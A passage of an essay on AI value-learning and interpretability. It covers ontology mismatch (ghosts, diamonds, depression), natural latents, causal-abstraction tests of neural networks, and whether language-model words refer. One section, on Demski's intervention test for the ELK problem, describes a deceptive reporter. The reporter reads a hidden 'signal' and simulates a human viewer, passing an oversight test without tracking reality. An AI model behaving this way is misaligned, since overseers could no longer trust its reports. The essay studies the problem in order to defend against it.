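The right end of the old corridor maps to the right end of the new one, so the agent goes where we would expect. A goal of standing on old square 3 would translate less neatly, giving new square 4 a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Being on the middle square would have that utility whatever the agent knows about its position. The old goal didn't specify whether the middle square counts, and the method treats it as half a success. Arbital advised asking the programmers in such cases.

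De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also does not use samples or history, because φ depends only on the structure of the two models. He expects a good match because both models resemble the same reality and should therefore resemble each other. That is reasonable for corridors but less clear for ghosts, because the method always returns some φ.

Suppose a farmer's model has two hidden states, "ancestors pleased" and "ancestors angry". Harvests are good in 90% of seasons when the ancestors are pleased and 10% when they are angry. The ancestors will be pleased next season with probability 0.5, or 0.7 if the farmer leaves an offering. A better model has wet and dry seasons with the same chances of a good harvest, and each is equally likely whatever the farmer does. If we match "pleased" with "wet" and "angry" with "dry", de Blanc's total is 0.34, all of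 it because offerings don't bring rain. If we match every state with an even mixture of the other model's two states, the total is 1.64. The first match has a much lower total and is therefore better, so the method would turn the goal of pleasing the ancestors into something close to a goal of wet weather.

Rain caused the harvests that the farmer credited to the ancestors, but he would hardly agree that he had been trying to please the rain. De Blanc's method needs a way to report that nothing fits, and the scoring method for "miasma" also needed one.

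### Learning that there are no ghosts

Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about whether ghosts were a problem at all. One commenter thought that people and their AIs would waste some effort on things that don't exist, with no further harm. Another suggested that the AI should do whatever would please ghosts if they were real. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) grants that someone who merely hopes that any ghosts are happy has nothing to worry about if there are none. So Demski makes the belief matter more. In his version, almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is how they justify honesty, diligence and not murdering family members. Then someone learns that there are no ghosts. Demski lists three ways this person might react:

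1. She drops the explanation and keeps her values. She still thinks that lying and murder are wrong.
2. She drops every value that she explained through ghosts. She still enjoys beauty, physical pleasure and dancing, but no longer attaches much value to truth or family.
3. She keeps some of those values and drops others, perhaps by asking what she would have come to value without the belief.

A fourth reaction came up in the comments on Wentworth's post. She might keep trying to make her ancestors happy in a more abstract sense, without thinking they are literally still around.

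On the latent-variable view, the reactions are different ways to extend *u* to a world without ghosts. If a person's model already gives that world some probability, *u* may have a value there, and an AI that knows her well can use that value. Demski agrees that this case poses no significant problem. The case is harder when she wouldn't trust her own reaction. An AI could predict that she will give up on honesty, but she might not want it to treat this as her real view. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to work out how to change her mind, and he considers this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

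The causal theory implies that "ghost" names nothing if there are no ghosts, so the AI can correctly tell her that her ancestors' ghosts are neither happy nor unhappy. The theory doesn't favour any of the first three reactions, which concern what to value rather than what a word names. It gives some support to the fourth, because her great-grandmother's name still refers to a real person who had wishes, and an AI could help someone act on them.

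We may not be able to tell from her behaviour which reaction is right. A commenter on Demski's post noted that someone who burns incense for the ghosts might also like incense, or want to do what the neighbours do. Another commenter replied that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so most would stay the same. That seems likely for most real believers, though Demski stipulates otherwise in the example.

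A reviewer of Wentworth's post tried to avoid the crisis by treating the person as still learning. Her values apply to a loose basic model, and every more detailed theory she might come to believe includes a map back to that model. Her values can then be defined under all of these theories by the same kind of composition that de Blanc used. But the basic model can't change, so it has to be loose enough to fit the truth. If it requires ghosts, every theory must include something that corresponds to them.

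### Which comes first for "diamond"?

A semantic externalist can accept that people think about diamonds by means of a latent variable and still deny that they care about the variable itself. People used "diamond" to name diamonds before anyone knew about carbon lattices. Suppose someone in 1750 wanted to keep her diamond safe, and her model of diamonds included the belief that no fire could burn one. If her model determined what "diamond" named, a stone that burned couldn't have been a diamond, and there might have been no diamonds at all. It seems better to say that she was wrong about diamonds. Her model is then evidence about what the word refers to, much as a witness's description is evidence about a suspect, and an AI can correct the model while still referring to the same stones.

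Wentworth's own premises support this reply. He cares about the actual state of the things he values, and he says that latent variables feel from the inside like pointers to real objects. An externalist would say that this feeling is correct in the case of diamonds.

The opposing argument is that the world contains too many things a word could refer to, and the qua problem showed that a causal link to a mined stone doesn't settle which of them the word names. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes a related point about babies, who learn new words from a handful of examples. If a baby began with a million possible meanings and each example ruled out half of them, three examples would still leave 125,000. So the baby must do nearly all the narrowing before hearing the word. On this view, a person's model of the world has already divided it into a few candidates, and the person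 uses the examples only to choose among them.

This is a good argument that a model helps to select the referent, but the model doesn't have to be right about it. A child can pick out dogs and be wrong about nearly everything inside them. Putnam's account allows for both, because people's interests partly determine which similarities are important, while only the samples determine what structure they share.

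For "diamond", the two views mostly lead to the same variable. An ordinary person's model includes something about the stone that makes it hard and bright, with the details left blank. The lattice fills that blank, so the latent variable's actual value depends on the lattice. The views would differ over a buyer whose "diamond" variable only summarised how a stone looks. If she bought cubic zirconia, she would have what she wants on the latent-variable view but a fake on the causal view. Many people may use words for kinds in both ways, as experiments by Tobia, Newman and Knobe suggested, so even this difference might depend on which sense the buyer has in mind.

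Some commenters thought that the practical problem would disappear once AI systems understood English. One of them, writing after the release of GPT-4, pointed out that people can already ask for butter and get it. This is a strong reply in the case of butter, and progress since then has strengthened it. Wentworth answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that an AI may understand a request perfectly without being trained to fulfil it, and that developers need to know which of its variables to train it on. Fluent English also doesn't settle the ghost case, because a system that has read a great deal about ghosts can describe all four reactions without being able to identify which one the believer would endorse.

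### Concepts that survive a new theory

If a concept is sure to reappear in any good model, it matters less whether we locate it in the mind or in the world. Wentworth and Lorell worked out when this is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but their models may contain different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable Λ has to explain everything that the two parts have in common:

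P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

They prove that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if each part alone is enough to determine hers:

Λ_Alice = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The second condition is sufficient because Bob's variable contains all the information the two parts share, which includes Alice's variable. It is necessary because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, so hers has to be a function of each. The temperature of a gas is an approximate example. We can determine it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about a distant chunk from the details of this one. The theorem allows for small errors of this kind.

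Two chips from one diamond should work in a similar way. We can learn the lattice from either chip, and once we know it, a flaw in one chip helps little in predicting flaws in the other. An AI that predicts both chips well and explains what they share must therefore represent the lattice in some form. But the chips may share an impurity that tints the whole stone, and the natural latent would then include the impurity. We would have to compare different stones to find what "diamond" names, so the choice of samples still matters.

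Suppose, by contrast, that someone blames a ghost for a creaking stair and a bad dream, which are in fact independent. No informative variable can be computed from each one separately, so no natural latent connects them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the person's ghost variable will translate. But two villagers who describe the same ghost may both mention a white robe because they grew up with the same story. The natural latent over their descriptions is probably the story. An AI that looked for the meaning of "ghost" in what people say would find a human-belief variable, and it might report that the ghost was well after checking only that the story was intact.

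The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions. The farmer expects offerings to improve the harvest and the AI doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

In a dialogue about whether the concept of a chair survives modern physics, a colleague of the researcher Daniel objected that physics completely replaces our old ideas, and that we keep using them to move furniture only because they are an approximation that is easy to use. Daniel answered that a good concept of a chair should contain only what many different theories about chairs share. If chairs turn out to be made of quantum fields instead of atoms, someone with that concept can keep making the same predictions about them. Both may be right, since a person can be wrong about what a chair is made of and still have a concept that doesn't need to change.

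*Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, extends the idea to models with many latent variables. *Elementary condensation* summarises its claim as roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data. But the variables in two models need not match one-to-one. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes two ways to model a random walk by dividing it into intervals at different points. No variable in one model corresponds exactly to a variable in the other, but a few variables in one approximately determine each variable in the other. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) makes a similar complaint about work on natural latents.

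### Depression

Words like "depression" fall between "diamond" and "ghost". People talk as if depression were one hidden condition causing a set of symptoms, but according to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A mind would still have reason to posit the hidden condition, because it can make the symptoms simpler to describe. Describing how often each combination of five yes-or-no symptoms occurs takes 31 numbers (2⁵ − 1). If a single yes-or-no condition explains the correlations among the symptoms, 11 numbers are enough, one for the condition and two for each symptom.

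Suppose an AI models all the links between symptoms but has no variable for depression, and a person wants to be rid of their depression. The two views can differ here even though nobody doubts that people suffer. If the word was meant for a single hidden cause and there isn't one, then it names nothing under a strict causal standard, while under a looser one it names the whole network of symptoms, because that network produced the cases people pointed to. On the latent-variable view, the AI should look for a function of its several variables that plays the same role as the person's single variable, which is the kind of match Eisenstat describes.

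Demski doubts that the AI should settle for the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. He proposes that people use their own model to judge whether the AI tracks what they care about. For example, they should believe that its estimate of depression is correlated with the truth, rather than with their own estimate. They can believe this without understanding how the AI thinks, just as a patient might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of her depression over her own. Putnam similarly relied on botanists to tell elms from beeches.

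This works well if the trusted expert is tracking something real. But the farmer may also believe that a priest knows the ancestors' moods better than he does, and an AI that copied the priest would then pass the same test. So people can't use the test to discover that a word names nothing unless they already have some reason to suspect it.

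## Finding a human-level variable inside a trained network

The farmer's seasons and the squares of de Blanc's corridor were given as short lists of named states, so it was clear what had to be matched. A trained neural network contains millions or billions of numbers and no list of named states. Even someone who knows exactly what "diamond" refers to still has to find the numbers that track diamonds and then show that the network relies on them.

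Probes can help find human-level variables in a network, but they can't show that the network uses them. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) designed a small network in which a probe picks up information that the network holds but never uses. They proposed instead changing a network's internal state and checking whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

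### Borrowing a number from another run

Their method relies on *causal abstraction*, a relation between two causal models. The low-level model is the network, and its variables are its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The high-level model is an algorithm with a few variables that people understand. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that τ can translate,

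τ(network run on *x* with *i*) = algorithm run on τ(*x*) with τ(*i*)

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same answer.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and we suspect that it computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*, storing the sum of the first two at some location along the way. We can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

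1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3. It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and record the activations at the suspected location. If we are right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that location with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis but is weaker evidence than it looks, because a location that held one of the other two partial sums would also have produced it. A less regular source input separates them:

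| What the location holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 | Answer with source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 11 + 1 = 12 | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| *x* + *z* | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| *x* alone | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A perfect abstraction scores 1. If the output is "yes" or "no", chance alone can give about 0.5.

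In the vault example, the base input could be a scene where the diamond stays on its pedestal, and the source input could be a scene where it is gone. If we copy the right variable from the source into the base, the predictor should forecast that a guard who reaches for the diamond will find nothing there.

### Directions instead of neurons

A variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

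*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. To test the guess that *h*₁ stores the first input, we run the network on (0, 1) but replace *h*₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If *h*₁ stored the first input, the replacement would have changed that input to true, and the network would have answered "true".

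The two neurons still encode both inputs, but as coordinates on axes rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the axes back, the first coordinate is exactly *x*₁. Swapping that coordinate gives a total of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

*Distributed alignment search* finds such rotations automatically. It starts with a rotation of a layer's activations, performs many interchange interventions on the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The method gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of coordinates and leaves another group for activity that doesn't matter to the task (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

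Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". With a "not" in both sentences, the implication runs the other way, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing instruments. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, the search found both variables with an accuracy of 1.00. A search through groups of whole neurons in the same layer reached 0.56, and the nearest match to the learned rotation that used whole neurons reached 0.51. (These are scores on the data that the researchers used to fit the rotation.)

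BERT's variable for word implication split almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.98, into one part for each word. BERT had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" side by side, rather than the fact that one implies the other. In a different network, trained to compare pairs of objects, a variable for "these two are the same" did not split this way. So even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what the variable is. A variable that seems to stand for diamond might consist of one part for "hard" and another for "clear", in which case it would also respond to cubic zirconia.

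The method can still distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price fell between two amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. Two algorithms that check the price against the limits matched the model with an accuracy of at least 0.85. Two others, one based on the distance from the midpoint and one that treats the whole range as a single variable, peaked at about 0.72. A random rotation gives about 0.60 for these two.

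Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number sum on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. Up to layer 4 they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total. In between, every partial sum matched the model only some of the time. The best was *x* + *y*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so *z* can't affect what it computes at *y*. They concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several algorithms, each for the inputs it fits. The more inputs such a combination covers, the less accurate it becomes. A variable for "diamond" might likewise exist in some scenes and not in others, and a reporter that always read the same location would then sometimes read something else.

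### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and small networks sometimes store information in ways that no rotation can separate. It would be natural to allow more flexible maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any invertible map of a layer's activations, the test becomes empty. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

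1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a complicated enough map recover the original input from a layer's state and compute *x* + *y*, even if the network never computes that sum. The third lets the map write back a state that makes the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. A network that adds *y* and *z* first would therefore pass every test for adding *x* and *y* first.

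The theorem establishes only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task in which a sentence names two people and the model must say which one receives something from the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the correct answer is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

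Of the four model sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest ever learn the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model instead rose as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. On a different task, comparing pairs of objects, the most flexible map scored over 80% on a much smaller network before any training.

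An untrained network has learned nothing about who gives mangoes to whom, so the algorithm must have come from the map. The dilemma in the paper's title is that developers may miss variables the network contains if they allow only linear maps, but can find whatever variable they look for if they allow any map.

Linear maps don't remove every doubt either. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map too may have learned part of the task. They also cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which found that many different algorithms can fit a single network. And *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under intervention doesn't by itself determine where in the network each human-level variable is. That also requires assigning each variable its own separate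 block of the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems count as running computations far too easily. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm for which a suitable map exists, but most such claims explain very little. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If she has a general variable for "these two are the same", she should also be able to do this with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, the variable is narrower than we thought.

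Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map failed on names that were not in its training data, although their maps had worked well on new examples with familiar names. The test cases therefore have to differ in kind from the ones used to find the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal variable in a non-linear way.

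Testing whether the map generalises seems the best available way to tell a variable the network uses from an artefact of the map. For the vault, developers could fit a map on ordinary scenes and test it on kinds of scene they had held back. But this wouldn't rule out the human-belief variable, because a capable predictor really does contain it and it may generalise just as well.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

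The strictest rule would allow no rotation, so researchers would have to look for human-level variables in individual neurons. Most had given up on this because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has too few for each concept to have its own.

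In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped study that image model years earlier. In the new interpretation, the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

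In November, a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that only a few neurons matter at any moment. In one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer and switching off the rest raised prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same allowance for error. Within each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so someone trying to interpret it would have far more neurons to examine.

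Later that month, Anthropic published its own evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different cases without ever contributing both at once. The paper also reports that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

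*Media Monitor* reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts, one of the inventors of distributed alignment search, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, thinks that people understand under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. The two November papers partly answer Potts by supplying measurements, but they do little to address Hilton's objection. A complete account of a network is also no longer the main goal at Anthropic, whose interpretability team explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it has moved towards work that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

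If most neurons do have a single function, developers have a reason to prefer simple maps regardless of which variable they hope to find. They would still need to combine neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This may be why using whole neurons worked so badly in the BERT experiment, where each variable took up hundreds of coordinates.

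A neuron can also have a single function that doesn't match any human word. The V-shape neuron stands for neither cats nor cars. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" to the output both when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is John the Evangelist. The neuron has a single, clear function, but it tracks a name rather than the evangelist someone might have been looking for.

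### Testing a reporter by changing its answers

Interventions could also test a reporter directly. Abram Demski's winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest was of this kind, and it works most naturally if the predictor is a Bayes net:

1. Someone questions the reporter about a predicted scene, and the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room.
2. The developers ask what would follow if that answer were "no".
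3. They find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "no".
4. They recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what they changed.
5. They ask the reporter other questions about the altered state, and a person judges whether the new answers make sense together.

A direct translator should do well because the developers have to change the predictor's variable for the diamond to change its answer, and the consequences then follow from the predictor's knowledge. A human simulator reads the video, which the predictor computes last. Changing the video leaves almost nothing to recompute, so the simulator's other answers might not fit the change.

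The first of the Alignment Research Center's two objections is that a predictor may not keep a given fact in a fixed place, which makes it hard to say what the smallest change is. This worry is realistic because, in the GPT-2 experiment, the partial sums were present for only some inputs.

The second is a reporter that fakes the intervention by relying on one small, fixed part of the predictor, called the "signal". As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human viewer. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and computes how a human would answer questions under that supposition. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than altering everything the predictor represents about the diamond, so the search in step 3 selects the change to the signal. The reporter then gives sensible answers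 about a missing diamond and passes the test, although the predictor's representation of the vault hasn't changed.

Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps succeed in much the same way, since the reporter does the reasoning that the test was supposed to find in the predictor. Developers could make this harder by checking the predictor's forecast as well as the reporter's answers. A fake intervention might leave the forecast unchanged, with the predicted guard still picking up a diamond that the reporter had just reported missing. But this check isn't enough by itself, because the flexible maps passed a test on the network's own output. The reporter would also have to be too simple to do the reasoning itself.

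### What a variable does and where a word came from

Causal abstraction identifies a variable by what it does inside the network, while the causal standard identifies a word's referent by what the word's use traces back to, which is outside the network. Two networks can therefore match on the first criterion and differ on the second. For example, two identical predictors could be trained, one on footage of lakes on Earth and the other on footage from Twin Earth that matches it pixel for pixel. They would end up with the same weights, and every interchange intervention would give the same result in both. But the liquid filmed for the first was H2O and the liquid filmed for the second was XYZ, and a test limited to the networks' internals can't detect that difference.

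Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this question by assuming that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and then ask how the states in between get theirs. On the account they use, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The last condition brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose a network has a variable for "these two are the same", but it treats one unequal pair as equal. We could call this a mistake, or we could say that the variable means *the same, or that particular pair*. On the second reading, the variable is never wrong, and an algorithm that computes this disjunction fits the network better than one that computes only sameness.

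They suggest that we may prefer the first algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. The causal standard gives another reason when the variable is supposed to translate a human word. If "diamond" names a lattice, a variable that also responds to one kind of zircon misclassifies those zircons, even if *diamond or that kind of zircon* perfectly describes what it responds to.

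To connect the two ideas, developers could run interchange interventions in the world as well as in the network. This would test the first of the two maps that Christiano and colleagues wanted to compose, the one from the AI's model to reality. For "diamond", it might go like this:

1. A laboratory supplies a diamond and a piece of cubic zirconia that look the same in the vault.
2. The developers swap the real stones and record what happens afterwards, such as the reading on a jeweller's heat probe.
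3. They show the network a scene with each stone, including enough about the stones' delivery for it to tell which is which.
4. They copy the candidate variable from the zirconia scene into the diamond scene and let the network forecast the heat probe's reading.
5. They check whether the swap inside the network and the swap in the vault lead to the same reading.

If the two agree for many different consequences, the candidate plays the same role in the network as the lattice does in the vault. The laboratory's stones also tie the candidate to the word, since they are the same kind of thing as the word's founding samples. A variable for how the stone looks should fail, because the stones look alike. A variable for what people believe about the stone should also fail, because changing viewers' beliefs may change what they pay for a stone but not how well it conducts heat.

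Some earlier problems remain. A flexible enough map could learn to pass the test, so developers would need to use a simple map and test it on consequences they had held back, perhaps how the stone burns. The test also works only for swaps that people can carry out and check, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether the variable keeps the same role during tampering that no person could detect.

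Developers would still need the training history to tell whether the variable in each Twin Earth predictor refers to water or XYZ, because the predictors have the same weights and the test would pass with water on Earth and with XYZ on Twin Earth. They would have to record where the training footage came from. They could also save copies of the network during training and note which data it was learning from when the variable first appeared, which would be the variable's closest equivalent to a baptism. All of this assumes that the network has a camera or some other sensor. A network that has learned about diamonds only from text is connected to them through what people have written.

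## A chatbot's use of “Peano”: do machine words inherit human reference?

After a reporter has matched a question to something in the AI's world model, it still has to put the result into words. When a chatbot replies "The diamond is in the room", people assume that its word "diamond" refers to diamonds, as theirs does. If the word refers to nothing when a machine produces it, the reply is neither true nor false, even if the AI's world model is good.

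### One false sentence about Peano

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways in which the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to trace them in the sand. In the second, a logic student called Luke sends them in a text message. He had never heard of Peano until he read a short article consisting of that one claim. The claim is false, since Gödel proved the theorem, but Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

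Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano through a chain of speakers, as Kripke describes.

Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The case for thinking that its "Peano" refers to Peano has three premises:

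1. A word's reference depends on its history in a community. The user needs no experience of the thing and no true beliefs about it.
2. The text that a model learns from has such a history.
3. The model belongs to the community in the way that matters.

The first two answer a common objection, that a model receives only strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they stand for. Luke also received only a string. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano.

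They leave the third premise open because membership may require an intention to use names as other people do. They argue that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities, but they grant that a model might lack even an undemanding one. Izzy's case doesn't help here because, although he has no contact with the world outside the screen, he has a human mind, which sceptics think a model lacks.

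### Water and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), rejects the first premise. To explain why a word refers to one thing, we have to explain why it doesn't refer to some other thing instead. Ostertag illustrates this with paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and only about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and two acquaintances who never had syphilis didn't.

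History can explain in the same way why "water" refers to H2O on Earth and not XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the word's history. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen, because oxygen has also been present every time anyone pointed at water.

This is the qua problem again, and a familiar remedy that Ostertag considers, deferring to chemists who use "water" only for pure H2O, doesn't solve it. Chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory what they mean depends on the experiment, for example on whether it is sensitive to isotopes. A theory that appeals only to the history of a word's use can't determine which of these uses fix its reference.

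The objection works against the claim that reference depends only on history, but it does much less to show that a model can't borrow a reference that people have already settled. On Devitt and Sterelny's theory, a child who learns the word "water" doesn't have to decide whether it names H2O or oxygen. The dispute is therefore about what borrowing requires. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they could intend to, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but doubts that either condition holds.

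### Training in place of an intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), assumes that language models have no mental states at all and argues that they can borrow reference anyway:

1. Kripke required an intention only to make sure that a new user continues the old practice, unlike the man who calls his aardvark Napoleon.
2. People need this intention at most when they learn a name. Afterwards they use the name more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently.
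3. Anything else that secures the same continuity would do instead.
4. Training secures it, because developers build models to use words as the training texts use them. A model without intentions can't decide to use a name differently, either.

Koch extends the conclusion to words such as "water" and "gold", which people pass on in the same way as names.

The philosopher Mitchell Green objected to the fourth step on the grounds that models represent words as vectors derived from statistics, which may not be how people do it, and that a model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that the claim was about what developers build models to do, whatever the mechanism. The causal theory also doesn't require a speaker to perceive the referent. Green suggests instead that a machine sensitive to grammar produces real words,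 with their ordinary reference. But grammar alone doesn't connect a name to anyone. Koch imagines a speaker who makes up the name "Buguhajorishka". If someone somewhere happens to be called that, the speaker hasn't referred to that person, however good the speaker's grammar is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the third step. They argue that words have meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't have such intentions. To support the first claim, they imagine Sita saying that a bat is stuck in the window. She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so what "bat" means here depends on what she intends.

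The intention need not be conscious. In their version of the Peano story, Lucy defers to an unreliable web page simply by acquiring a concept of Peano from it, and that concept then explains her uses of the name. If she later named her aardvark Peano, a second concept would explain her uses of the name for the aardvark.

They support the second premise by arguing that nothing in a model could function as Lucy's two concepts do. The model converts text into vectors, using one vector for every occurrence of "bat" and another for every occurrence of "Muhammad", and then learns only which pieces of text tend to follow which.

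But the shared vector is only the starting point. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, keeps updating its representation of each word based on context. By the time the model answers, "Paris" can have one representation in a question about capitals and another in "Paris, Texas". If the same is true of the two kinds of bat, and the difference affects what the model writes, these states do much of what Lucy's two concepts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the states are *about* bats, but that is the point in dispute, and the shared starting vector doesn't show that they are right.

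They also imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on texts in this language would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond only to statistical proxies for meaning. This needn't trouble an externalist, since Putnam's Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ also match internally even though their words refer to different liquids.

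### Designers, and theories made for people

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, agrees that a chatbot's names can refer but denies that training passes on a chain of reference. Its first premise is that training uses human texts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. Its second premise is that a device can state truths because its makers designed it to. A thermostat that displays 70.3 °F states a truth if that is the temperature, even though the thermostat has no intentions. On this view, ChatGPT's answers are true or false because its makers designed it to give true and relevant answers. An identical network that formed by accident would produce the same text but would not state anything, because no one designed it to.

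The evidence for the first premise is weak, because the article relies on ChatGPT's own account of how it works. According to one of the answers it reprints, such accounts come from public documents rather than introspection. According to another, the vector for "Botticelli" inherits its shape from how people have used the name, which sounds closer to Koch's view.

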